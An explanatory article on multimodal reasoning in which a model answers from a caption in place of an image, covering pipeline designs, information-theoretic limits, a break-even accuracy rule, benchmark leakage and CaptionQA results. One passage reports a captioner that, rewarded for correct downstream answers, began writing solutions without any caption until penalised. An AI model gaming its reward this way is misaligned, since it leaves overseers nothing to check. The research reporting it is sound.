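# Captions in place of images in multimodal reasoning: accuracy and ease of inspection

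## How a model can reason from a caption instead of an image

Multimodal reasoning means answering a question from more than one kind of input, usually a picture and some text, such as a physics problem with a diagram or a photograph with a question about what someone in it is wearing. An AI system can take in the picture directly, or it can have one model describe the picture in words and another work out the answer from those words alone. Any such description is a caption, whether a person or a model wrote it and whether it runs to one sentence or several hundred words. The captioner is the person or model that writes the caption, and the reasoner is the model that works out the answer.

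Researchers argue that a model's answers are as good when it reasons from a caption as when it reasons from the image itself, and that people can check words more easily than the inside of a neural network.

### From pixels to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the sequence of embeddings to compute how probable each possible next token is. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model with an image encoder attached, so it can take images as well as text. The usual encoder, as described in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), cuts the image into small squares called patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector. A transformer, the type of network that also underlies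 language models, then adjusts each vector based on all the others. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

The patch vectors from the image encoder must have the same number of dimensions as the language model's word embeddings. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper behind the open model LLaVA, converts them with a single trained matrix W, which multiplies the encoder's output Z to give a sequence of vectors W·Z of the right size. Later systems use a small network instead of the matrix, but the next step is the same. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

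The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, a small network merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the resulting number of tokens as height times width, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore yields 3,136 patches and 784 visual tokens. Google's Gemma 3 cuts the same image into 4,096 smaller patches but averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

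When a model reads an image directly, its input contains visual tokens, which are vectors placed among the word embeddings. Each word embedding comes from a finite list, so anyone can look up which word it stands for, but a visual token can take any value and has no dictionary. When a caption replaces the image, the reasoner receives only word embeddings. The captioner is usually a VLM, so it still needs visual tokens to write the caption, but any visual detail missing from the caption is unavailable to the reasoner.

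### Three arrangements

In a direct image pipeline, one VLM receives the image and the question and answers with no separate caption:

answer = VLM(image, question)

A caption-only pipeline has two steps, and the reasoner never receives the image:

caption = captioner(image)
answer = reasoner(caption, question)

A caption-assisted pipeline gives the reasoner both, so the reasoner has to be a VLM:

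answer = VLM(image, caption, question)

The captioner and the reasoner can be the same model. In *Caption This, Reason That* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the images in a task and then reasoned from its own descriptions. In one setup the captions replaced the images (caption-only), and in the other each caption followed its image (caption-assisted).

Not all published systems are strictly caption-only. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a text-only reasoner questions a small VLM about the image over as many as five turns, and gets information about the image only through that conversation. But the small VLM, which has access to the image, then writes the final answer.

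Captions also differ in whether the captioner writes them without seeing the question (question-blind) or after seeing it (question-aware). *From Images to Textual Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a photograph of an orange boat in front of wind turbines and a question about the things spinning in the background. A captioner that hasn't seen the question will probably describe the boat and omit the turbines, which the reasoner needs to know about. Guo and colleagues therefore captioned the parts of the image most relevant to the question, then turned the captions into practice questions with answers. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that call for outside knowledge, the share of these question-answer pairs that contained the true answer to the real question rose from 48% to 58%. The accuracy of the final answers rose by less than one point,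 from 39.8% to 40.6%.

Question-aware captions are not always better than ordinary ones, and a captioner may answer the question instead of describing the image. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, found that ordinary captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B served a text-only reasoner better than question-aware ones, probably because the model had been trained far more on ordinary captioning. When they then trained the captioner with a reward for each correct answer from the reasoner, it began to solve the problems itself. They had to add a penalty for outputs that led to a correct answer but contained no caption. Such outputs may improve accuracy, but they do not describe the image, so a person cannot check them against it.

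### One scene, three ways

*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test that replaced images with captions. The example comes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The image shows a green sphere at the back, a large cyan cube on the right, and a small yellow cube partly hidden behind a small cyan metal cube. The question is what shape the small yellow object is.

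With the image as input, the VLM answered that it was a cube. This is correct.

For the caption-only version, another model, InternVL3-14B, described the scene in about 175 words. It described the two cyan cubes and the sphere correctly, and mentioned the surface finishes and soft shadows. It wrote that most of the yellow object was hidden and that its exact shape was difficult to identify, "but it appears cylindrical or rounded based on the visible portion." Given this caption, the VLM answered that the object was a cylinder.

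Given the caption, "cylinder" is the sensible answer, though it leaves out the captioner's uncertainty. The captioner made the error, and the reasoner could not correct it without the pixels that showed an edge or a flat face.

A caption-assisted pipeline would have given the VLM both the image and the misleading sentence. Fu and colleagues did not test this, and the result is hard to predict. The VLM could have relied on the image over the caption, or it could have relied on the caption and got wrong a question that it answers correctly without one. Fu and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues in which VLMs, given an image and a text that disagreed, systematically favoured one of the two.

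### Captions for models that could not take images

The method began as a workaround, because the strongest language model open to researchers in 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3, accepted only text. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) presented a system called PICa, in which an off-the-shelf captioning model wrote a sentence about the photograph. GPT-3 then received that sentence and the question, preceded by up to 16 solved examples. One caption described people standing in a parking lot with umbrellas as it snowed. When asked for the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen, GPT-3 answered 32 degrees.

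PICa scored 48.0% on OK-VQA, against 39.4% for the best earlier system, which had trained on the whole dataset. PICa's language model, GPT-3, reached 30.1% with no description of the image, so part of the score did not depend on the image. Adding a machine-written caption raised the score to 46.9%, and using five human-written captions together raised it to 53.3%, so a fuller description helped.

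The weakness showed on VQAv2, a dataset with more questions about visual detail. PICa scored 56.1%, while a trained model that took in image features scored 73.8%. In one failure, the caption mentioned a man flying through the air on a snowboard. When asked the colour of his jacket, GPT-3 guessed black, but it was red. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a caption is only a partial description, and they cited figures showing that people scored 40.8% on the same dataset from the question alone, 57.5% with a caption and 83.3% with the image. Since people also did much worse with a caption than with the image, a better reasoner would not have closed the gap.

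Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, turned the workaround into a general design in which separately trained models for vision, sound and language exchange information in plain text. For first-person video, their system captioned key moments and assembled the captions into a log of the day. A language model then answered questions from the log, such as why the camera wearer had gone to the front porch (to receive a package). Zeng and colleagues were also early to claim that this design is transparent, because the text gives "an interpretable window" onto what the system is doing, and people without technical training can use it too.

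Img2LLM, by Guo and colleagues, followed at the end of 2022. It gave the language model question-aware captions together with practice questions and answers about the same picture. The practice questions raised accuracy more than the captions did. With a mid-sized language model, captions alone gave 46.1% on VQAv2, practice questions alone 57.9%, and the two together 59.5%. The largest version beat Flamingo, an early large VLM, by 5.6 points on VQAv2 but trailed it by 5 on OK-VQA. Flamingo took more than 500,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to train, while Img2LLM needed no joint training of vision and language.

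### Why the method survived

VLMs that take images well are now common, so the original reason has gone. Others have replaced it.

One reason to use captions is that they can make a model less expensive to run. High-resolution images take up a large share of the tokens that a model can hold at once, according to Fu and colleagues. By the Qwen3-VL formula, a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels takes 4,096 tokens, far more than most captions. The saving is greatest for sparse diagrams. *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces a geometry figure to four short sentences that name the points on a circle, the diameter, the other lines and one angle of 126°. Captions save less on smaller pictures. The 175-word CLEVR caption probably comes to more than 200 tokens, not much below the 256 that Gemma 3 uses for an image, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charges for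 at most 384 tokens per image in a model from August 2026. The captioner must also process the picture before describing it, so a caption saves most when a long conversation returns to the same image many times.

Captions also reduce the training needed to adopt a new language model. Changing the language model inside a VLM means aligning vision and language again. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and then the whole model on roughly 2.1 trillion more. Captions need no such alignment, since any language model can read text. Gou and colleagues' main argument is that the language models inside VLMs lag behind the best text-only reasoners, while a captioner, once trained, can work with each new reasoner as it appears. Huang and colleagues similarly paired a 7-billion-parameter VLM with DeepSeek-R1, a strong text-only reasoner.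 Products use the idea too. The Chinese company Z.AI offers image analysis as an add-on for coding assistants, described on its *vision mcp server* page. This advantage will shrink if the best reasoners all come to accept images themselves.

### Accuracy and inspection

The remaining reason to use a caption is transparency. Whether a caption makes the reasoning easier to inspect is a separate question from whether it preserves accuracy, though people tend to confuse the two.

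Accuracy is fairly simple to test in principle, by giving a model the image, then the caption, and counting the right answers in each case. Testing ease of inspection requires a human or automated reader and errors for that reader to find, such as a false statement in the caption or a step in the argument that does not follow. A pipeline can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a captioner that includes the solution in its description may raise accuracy but leave the reader with less reasoning to check.

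*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a serious argument that captions help with inspection. When a text-only model reasons from a caption, an error in its reasoning can't be an error of perception, because all the perception happened earlier. The CLEVR example partly supports this. Anyone who reads the caption can find the phrase that led to the answer "cylinder", but only someone who also looks at the picture can tell that the phrase is false.

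Liang and colleagues won a 2025 competition on SeePhys, a set of physics problems with diagrams. They claim that captions are an interpretable bridge between image and text, "improving both reasoning depth and transparency." Their experiments measured only accuracy, not whether captions make errors easier to find. On 200 physics problems, OpenAI's model o3 marked each final answer right or wrong, including many answers that o3 itself had written. A second set of tests, on geometry, also reported only the percentage correct.

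The paper's own captions give some reason for doubt. For the physics problems, the captioner received the question as well as the diagram. One problem asks how much a railway crane can lift before it tips over, and its caption ends with the first step of the solution, which is to sum the moments about the right-hand rail to find the maximum load. The paper's most accurate system also gave the reasoner the original image, so someone reading the caption could not tell whether a given step relied on the caption or the image.

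## What a caption can carry in theory, and why a lossy one can still help

A captioner that works only from an image cannot add information the image lacks. Yet models sometimes answer more questions correctly from a caption than from the image it describes. Information theory explains both facts if we distinguish the information a caption contains from the information a particular model can extract from it.

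### The limit on an ideal reasoner

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let Q be the question, A the correct answer and C the caption, and let I(A; C | Q) stand for the information that the caption gives about the answer to someone who already knows the question. By a basic theorem called the data-processing inequality:

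I(A; C | Q) ≤ I(A; image | Q)

The proof is short. The image and the caption together give the same total information about the answer, whichever one counts first:

I(A; image | Q) + I(A; C | image, Q) = I(A; C | Q) + I(A; image | C, Q)

The second term on the left is zero. The captioner worked only from the image and perhaps the question, so the caption adds no information for someone who has both. The last term on the right, which cannot be negative, is the size of the loss: how much someone who had read the caption could still learn from the image.

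An ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how images, captions and answers are related, would never be less accurate with the image than with the caption, because it could write the caption itself and answer from that. It can be equally accurate with the caption alone only if the caption keeps everything in the image that bears on the answer. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for the vectors that encoders produce, and concludes that no later step can recover relevant information lost in encoding.

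The theorem assumes that the captioner has no source of information besides the image, which may not hold. One caption used in *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) identifies a photograph as showing "Maya's whiteboard", and the name may well come from somewhere other than the picture. The theorem also assumes that the reasoner has no access to the image. *MIRL* (2026) applies a similar inequality to a single VLM that describes an image and then reasons from its description, but this is only an analogy, because the model still has the visual tokens in its context while it reasons.

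The theorem also does not compare the caption with the information a VLM extracts from the pixels, and a VLM's encoder loses information too. *Position* (2025) argues that some visual detail is permanently lost when a model converts image features into vectors that suit its language model, and that no amount of reasoning in text can make up for the loss. A captioner with a better encoder could therefore supply details that the VLM's own visual tokens lack.

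### Counting bits on a grid

A scene might have five objects on an 8 by 8 grid, at most one to a cell, each with one of 12 combinations of shape and colour. There are 7,624,512 ways to choose the five cells and 12⁵ = 248,832 ways to assign the combinations, so there are about 1.9 trillion possible scenes. If all are equally likely, specifying one takes about 41 bits.

Suppose the caption gives each object's shape and colour but gives its position only by quadrant, as in "a red cube at the top left". Specifying one of 64 cells takes 6 bits and specifying a quadrant takes 2, so the caption leaves out 4 bits per object. That is about 20 bits in all, or roughly half the information in the scene.

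How much this matters depends on the question. An ideal reasoner can count the red objects as well from the caption as from the image, but it cannot tell from the caption whether two objects in the same quadrant touch. For other questions, the caption is enough only some of the time. Suppose a scene has one red cube and one blue sphere, in different columns, and the question is which is further left. In four cases out of seven they are in opposite halves of the grid, and the caption gives the answer. In the other three they are in the same half, and the reasoner has to guess. Overall, it will be right 79% of the time, against 100% from the image.

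Adding a few words to give the rows and columns would repair this caption completely. Text can easily hold 41 bits. In principle, 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry more than 3,000 bits, though ordinary English uses only part of that capacity. Photographs are harder to put into text, since an uncompressed colour image of 896 by 896 pixels takes up 19 million bits. Most of those bits are irrelevant to any one question, but a question-blind captioner has to select what to keep without being given the question.

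### Usable information

The inequality concerns a reasoner that can extract everything its input contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced it with a reasoner limited to a given set of models, M (their own letter is V). Each model sees an input X, either the image or the caption, and assigns a probability p to the correct answer. It then pays a penalty of −log₂ p, which is zero for certainty, 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 2 bits for p = 1/4. Their definition is:

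usable information in X = lowest average penalty without X − lowest average penalty with X

where "lowest" means the best that any model in M can do. If M contains every possible function, this reduces to ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds again. With a smaller set it can fail.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an intercepted message in code. The coded text contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from it. A reader without that power can use almost none of this information, so decrypting the message creates usable information. They make the same point about images. The features a network computes from pixels add no new information about what the picture shows, but they make what it shows easier to predict.

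A captioner can help a reasoner in the same way. Suppose the question is which quadrant of an image holds an object. Without any input, the best guess gives each quadrant a probability of 1/4 and incurs a penalty of 2 bits. If the best model in M gives the right quadrant a probability of 1/2 after reading the image, only 1 of the image's 2 bits about the answer is usable. If the same model gives the right quadrant a probability of 0.95 after reading a caption that names it, the caption's usable information is 1.93 bits.

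*Caption This, Reason That* reports a case where captions helped, in a test with objects that could appear in only four places. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 44% of simple location questions correctly from the images and 73% from its own captions. The model wrote those captions from the same images, so they could not add any new information. But the researchers had told it to state each object's category and location, which was all the questions required, and captioning each image separately gave it more computation, so the change from pixels to words may not explain the whole gain.

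A stronger text-only reasoner can also make up for what a caption loses, as *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) concluded from results on OK-VQA.

Usable information depends on the reader, so a caption that suits one reasoner may not suit another. Gou and colleagues compared three reasoners as sources of feedback for training their captioner. Feedback from the mid-strength reasoner gave the best final accuracy, 53.2%, against 51.9% with a weaker reasoner and 51.3% with a stronger one. They suspect that training with the strong reasoner rewarded captions that left out details, because that reasoner could manage with brief ones.

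In their definition, Xu and colleagues require that the models in M be able to ignore their input, which guarantees that extra input never hurts the best of them on average. This isn't guaranteed for a real VLM. In *Caption This, Reason That*, on questions that required remembering an object's category, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79% with images alone and 73% when each image came with a caption.

### The break-even rule

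Whether a caption-only pipeline beats a direct one comes down to four numbers:

- s, the chance that the caption states the needed facts correctly
- t, the reasoner's accuracy when it does
- g, the reasoner's accuracy when it does not
- v, the accuracy of the direct image pipeline on the same questions

The caption-only pipeline's accuracy is st + (1 − s)g. It wins when

st + (1 − s)g > v, or equivalently s > (v − g) / (t − g)

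as long as t is greater than g. On a test with four options, g might be 0.25, the rate for guessing. With t = 0.90 and v = 0.70, s must exceed 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69. The caption can fail on three questions in ten and still come out just ahead. But if t is no higher than v, no caption can win, however complete.

On the grid, the question about left and right has s = 4/7, t = 1 and g = 1/2, which gives the 79% above. A VLM that answers this question from the image correctly less than 79% of the time would do better with the quadrant caption, even though the caption omits half the information in the scene.

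Real values for these variables come from Kim and colleagues' study of AI agents that store screenshots, video-game frames and photographs and later answer questions about them. On 245 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 53.9% from the images and 75.6% from the dataset's reference captions, which an AI judge had found sufficient to answer every question. So v is 0.539 and t is about 0.756. The answers were free-form, and the study excluded questions that a model could answer without the stored material, so g should be near zero. That puts the break-even s at about 0.71. Captions that Qwen3-VL-4B wrote without seeing the questions were sufficient in only 67% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini's in 61%. As the rule predicts, accuracy was lower with both sets of captions than with the images, at 48.6% and 46.9%.

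With Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, the rule predicts a score of at least 50.9% (0.673 × 0.756), but the model scored lower. So t must have been lower with these captions than with the reference captions. Perhaps errors elsewhere in the captions misled the reasoner, or the judge passed some insufficient captions.

### Omissions and false statements

Captions that omit the needed detail and captions that get it wrong both count towards g, but they affect it differently. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the question is what appears beside the mouse cursor in a screenshot, and the answer is a small loading spinner. GPT-4o-mini's caption omits the spinner, and Qwen3-VL-4B's calls it "a small gear icon". A reasoner with the first caption can only guess or draw on general knowledge, so g is around the guessing rate or somewhat above it. A reasoner that trusts the second will answer "a gear", and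 g falls towards zero.

*Pointwise* usable information, from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), shows the difference for a single question. It is log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer with the input, minus log₂ of the probability without it. The result is about zero for an omission and negative for a false statement. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would do better to ignore the input. In the CLEVR scene with the hidden yellow cube, a model with no caption might give each of three shapes a probability of 1/3. If the phrase "cylindrical or rounded" lowered the probability of "cube" to 1/10, the result would be −1.7 bits.

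*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a caption less for leaving something out than for misleading. A text-only model answers multiple-choice questions from the caption and, except on yes-or-no questions, may choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. On a question with four options, declining to answer scores 0.30, slightly more than a random guess would earn on average.

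Omissions are also easier to detect than false statements. When Yang and colleagues withheld the caption altogether, their main reader, Qwen2.5-72B, declined to answer about 93% of the time. A system could then use the image to answer those questions. A false statement gives no comparable signal, because it supplies the reasoner with an answer and nothing indicates that the answer is wrong.

### What question-aware captions change

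A question-aware captioner can select the facts relevant to the question, so it can achieve a higher s with the same number of words. For the question about the cube and the sphere, it needs to convey only one bit. *PromptCap* (2022) trained an early captioner of this kind. GPT-3 produced the training captions by rewriting general captions to help answer particular questions. The researchers then checked whether GPT-3 could infer the answer from each new caption, which in effect filtered the captions for high s.

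Question-aware captions may have an advantage over ordinary ones only after training. Gou and colleagues' question-aware captions overtook ordinary ones after training, averaging 53.2% against 51.1% over seven sets of maths and science problems. With both kinds of caption, the reasoner also received a tentative solution from the captioner. Ordinary captions can also improve if a better model writes them. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, a small text-only reasoner exceeded 75% with captions from the two largest of four captioners.

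In the extreme case, a question-aware caption can contain only the answer, which would give the highest possible accuracy but leave a person nothing to check.

### As direct image reading improves

As v rises, captions need a higher s to break even. The table gives the break-even s at t = 0.90 for captions that fail mainly by omission (g = 0.25) and for those that fail mainly by false statements (g = 0.05).

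| Direct accuracy v | Break-even s, mostly omissions | Break-even s, mostly false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | cannot win | cannot win |

With g = 0.25, each point of direct accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the required s. When direct accuracy is near 100%, captions have almost no room to improve on it. On CaptionQA, GPT-5 answered close to 98% of questions correctly from the images, and the text-only reader scored about 9 points lower from GPT-5's captions. Even with t at 0.99, a caption would have to state the needed facts more than 98% of the time to beat GPT-5's direct accuracy. The 98% is somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 as one of two models to check the questions, and accepted a question without human review only if both models answered it correctly from the image.

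Some progress in VLMs also helps captions, since a model that sees more can write better ones, which raises s. But when a model learns to make better use of what it already sees, only v rises. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to answer short factual questions about stored images, using correct answers the model had given from reference captions. They then rewarded it for correct answers to the full questions. Its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.3% on a larger test in which people had picked out the relevant images and text. The training used captions, but the finished model answered from the images.

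## Tests that swap the image for a caption

The most direct way to test a caption is to replace the image with it and ask the same questions again. Researchers usually take the questions from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The two largest studies of this kind seem to disagree. Fu and colleagues found that captions did nearly as well as images on most of nine popular benchmarks. Yang and colleagues, who built CaptionQA, found that accuracy fell by about nine points even with the best captions.

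### Nine benchmarks with and without the picture

In May 2026, Fu and colleagues published results for eight open VLMs from three families (InternVL3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered every question with the image, with a caption instead, with no image, with a blank white image, and with random noise. InternVL3-14B wrote one set of captions for all eight models. A language model marked the answers, and a second one agreed with about 97% of its marks on a sample.

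Two of their measures matter most here:

Visual Dependence = (accuracy with image − accuracy with no image) / accuracy with image

Caption Substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

Visual Dependence is the share of its accuracy that a model loses without the image. The name of the other measure, Caption Substitution, is a little misleading, because a high value means the caption is a poor substitute for the image. Zero means the caption works as well as the image, and a negative value means it works better.

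The table gives averages over the eight models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Typical task | With image | No image | Visual Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe the region inside a red box | 73.5 | 1.6 | 97.8 |
| WorldVQA | Name a dog's breed | 7.2 | 0.8 | 88.8 |
| CountBench | Count objects in a photograph | 78.6 | 9.5 | 87.9 |
| InfoVQA | Find a fact in an infographic | 66.0 | 16.9 | 74.4 |
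| SPARKLE-Basic | Compare distances between labelled points | 56.5 | 20.9 | 63.0 |
| CLEVR | Count or identify solids in a generated scene | 88.8 | 38.2 | 57.0 |
| SPARKLE-TSP | Find the shortest route through a set of objects | 7.2 | 4.8 | 34.5 |
| MMMU | Answer a college-level question with a figure or table | 46.5 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| RealWorldQA | Compare objects in an everyday photograph | 5.5 | 6.1 | −10.7 |

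Without the image, models could do almost nothing on RefCOCO but lost less than four points on MMMU. Middling scores are harder to interpret. Models scored 38.2% on CLEVR without the image, but its scenes are computer-generated, so general knowledge doesn't help, and the score must come mostly from guessing among a few possible colours, shapes and numbers.

In about a third of the 72 model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Average Caption Substitution was close to zero on most benchmarks and slightly negative on MMMU and SPARKLE-Basic. It was higher on CLEVR and SPARKLE-TSP, which depend on where things are.

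Results on MMMU illustrate the second measure, Caption Substitution. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 58.0% from the images and had a Caption Substitution of 5.2%, so it must have scored about 55.0% from the captions, since (58.0 − 55.0) / 58.0 = 0.052. InternVL3.5-30B scored 45.3% from the images and had a Caption Substitution of −26.2%, which implies a score of about 57.2% from the captions. Qwen3-VL-30B's lead of nearly 13 points with images therefore disappeared when captions replaced them, leaving the two models about level.

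The same calculation for all eight models gives an average of 49.3% with captions and 46.5% with images. But the three InternVL3.5 models account for all of this gain. Their average rose from 40.4% with images to 51.6% with captions, while the other five models' average fell from 50.2% to 47.9%.

All three InternVL3.5 models scored lower on MMMU with the image than with neither image nor caption. Fu and colleagues suspect that these models had absorbed MMMU answers during training and that the images distracted them. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding captions raised their scores by about seven points, so the models could use visual information when it was in words. The test may also have passed images to these models incorrectly. InternVL3.5-14B scored almost nine points lower with images than its predecessor, InternVL3-14B, although *InternVL3.5* (2025), the developers'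 report, finds that the two perform about equally on general tests of image understanding.

### Weak points in the comparison

The captions came from a 14-billion-parameter model even when the reasoner had 1 billion. A small VLM that does better with such a caption benefits from a much larger model's image recognition, so the result doesn't show that it works better with text than with images. The bias is reversed for the largest models. When CaptionQA asked for very long captions, those from InternVL3-14B scored 73.8 and those from Qwen3-VL-30B scored 87.1, so Qwen3-VL-30B was probably given worse captions than it could have written.

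Some of the accuracies are also too low for a ratio to be reliable. On RealWorldQA, WorldVQA and SPARKLE-TSP, the average with the image was under 10%. If a model scores 5% from images and 7% from captions, its Caption Substitution is −40%, though the difference is only two questions in a hundred. These three benchmarks supply 24 of the 72 pairs and count as much as the others in the averages that Fu and colleagues use to compare model families.

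The 5.5% average that Fu and colleagues report for RealWorldQA is almost certainly wrong. Their eight models included the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3, which scores 58.2 in *InternVL3* (2025), and the smallest InternVL3.5 model, which scores 57.6 in the InternVL3.5 report. If those two had matched their published scores and the other six had got every question wrong, the average would still have been above 14%. The prompt or the marking probably failed on this benchmark. Scores on MMMU look low too. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives at least 74% for the 30-billion-parameter model that scored 58.0% in this test. Differences in set-up could explain the gap and might have lowered the caption scores as well, but a test that underestimates accuracy with images makes captions look better by comparison.

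Fu and colleagues contradict themselves about RefCOCO, listing it in one passage among the benchmarks whose images are hard to put into words and in another among those where image and caption are interchangeable. The benchmark clearly requires the image or some description of it, but it is uncertain whether a caption is enough.

They also found that larger models depended less on images. Average Visual Dependence fell from 73–74% in the smallest models to 68–70% in the 30-billion-parameter ones, and they suggest that larger models already know more of the answers. Their MMMU figures don't fit this explanation. Knowledge should help most on MMMU, but Visual Dependence there rose with model size, from 18.6% at 2 billion parameters to 19.9% at 30 billion for Qwen3-VL, and from 5.5% at 1 billion to 14.7% at 14 billion for InternVL3.

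Their best-supported finding is that models can answer many MMMU questions without the picture. Other researchers have found the same with different models and methods.

### Benchmark leakage

Benchmark leakage is any way a model can get the right answer without using the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) collects examples. One question asks for the capital of Nebraska, which a model can answer from general knowledge without looking at the map. Another asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle", which includes the answer in its wording. Other questions do need the picture, but the model has probably seen them and their answers during training.

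The researchers gave eight language models the questions from six benchmarks without the images. The share of questions that at least six of the models answered correctly was 57.2% in ScienceQA and 46.2% in AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. On MMMU, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without images, about twice the 22.1% expected from guessing. The clearest sign of memorised questions came from a vision-language model called Sphinx-X-MoE. After training on images and text, it scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, compared with 25.7% for the language model it was built on. Adding the images raised its score by only 1.2 points.

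More recent language models do even better without pictures. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) gave five models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. The models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses right 22.1% of the time when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 51.2% means that it knows about 37% of the answers.

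Benchmark leakage makes captions look better than they are. Suppose a model answers a share b of the questions correctly whatever it receives. Then:

measured loss from captions = (1 − b) × loss on the other questions

If 40% of the questions can be answered without the picture (b = 0.4) and captions lower accuracy by 15 points on the rest, the test will show a loss of 9 points. In Fu and colleagues' test on MMMU, accuracy was less than four points higher with the image than without it, so replacing the image with a caption could lower accuracy very little.

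Benchmark designers have responded by filtering out questions that models can answer without the image. The 2024 study produced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions, by discarding every question that more than two of the eight language models could answer without the picture, then checking the rest by hand. According to Fu and colleagues, MMMU-Pro removes the MMMU questions that models can solve from the text and adds harder wrong options. Yuan and colleagues removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of their pool, because the five text-only models answered them correctly too often. They then removed questions that nearly every VLM got right and questions with faulty answers. Only 15.7% of MMMU passed all three filters.

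On the 7,262 questions that remained, the average score of 27 VLMs was 20.3 points lower than on the full pool, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). So benchmark leakage does little harm to model rankings, since all the models benefit from it. It does more harm to comparisons between images and captions, because these measure the size of the difference in scores.

Researchers can also write questions that models can rarely answer without the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new questions for 540 images from existing benchmarks. Without the images, six small open VLMs scored between 1% and 9%. The questions Gemini wrote from the image alone were the hardest, though human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of its answers to them. The paper did not test captions, but a model given a caption would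 get much less help from general knowledge on questions like these.

### Fifty questions about every image

Yang and colleagues built CaptionQA to measure how much of an image's usefulness survives in a caption. It came out in November 2025 and appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2026. It has 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, around 50 for each image. The images are photographs, documents, product pages from online shops, and scenes from the point of view of a robot or a person doing a task.

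Yang and colleagues began with a list of 69 kinds of information that an application might need, such as the material of a product or whether a drawer is open. Three OpenAI models wrote questions for each kind. To address benchmark leakage, the researchers gave each question to Qwen2.5-72B ten times without the image, shuffling the options, and dropped the question if the model beat chance by more than a small margin. Two VLMs then checked the remaining questions, and people revised the disputed ones. In samples of 50 questions from each type of image, these checks raised the share of correct questions from 86–88% to 95–100%.

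A VLM describes each image without seeing the questions, and Qwen2.5-72B then answers them from the description. Declining a question scores 1/K + 0.05 points, where K is the number of real options, so declining one with four options scores 0.30.

Because of this rule, scores do not start from zero. When the reader had captions that the model Mistral Small wrote for photographs, it declined to answer about 96% of the time, yet those captions still scored 35.8 out of 100. A caption that scores 50 is therefore much less than half as useful as the picture.

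Yang and colleagues also had several VLMs answer the questions directly from the images. Replacing the images with a model's captions lowered its score by about 9 points for GPT-5 and about 32 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model. The loss, shown in points in the table, depended heavily on the type of image.

| Captioner | Product pages | Documents | Photographs | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
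| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

A product page presents a few facts about one object, and much of it is already text. A robot may need details that captions often omit, such as which way a handle faces or whether one box is resting on another. For a question about how some black boxes in a robot scene were placed relative to the papers on the same shelves, captions from only about a tenth of the models led to the right answer. Every model's caption led to the right answer when the question was whether a scene was indoors or outdoors.

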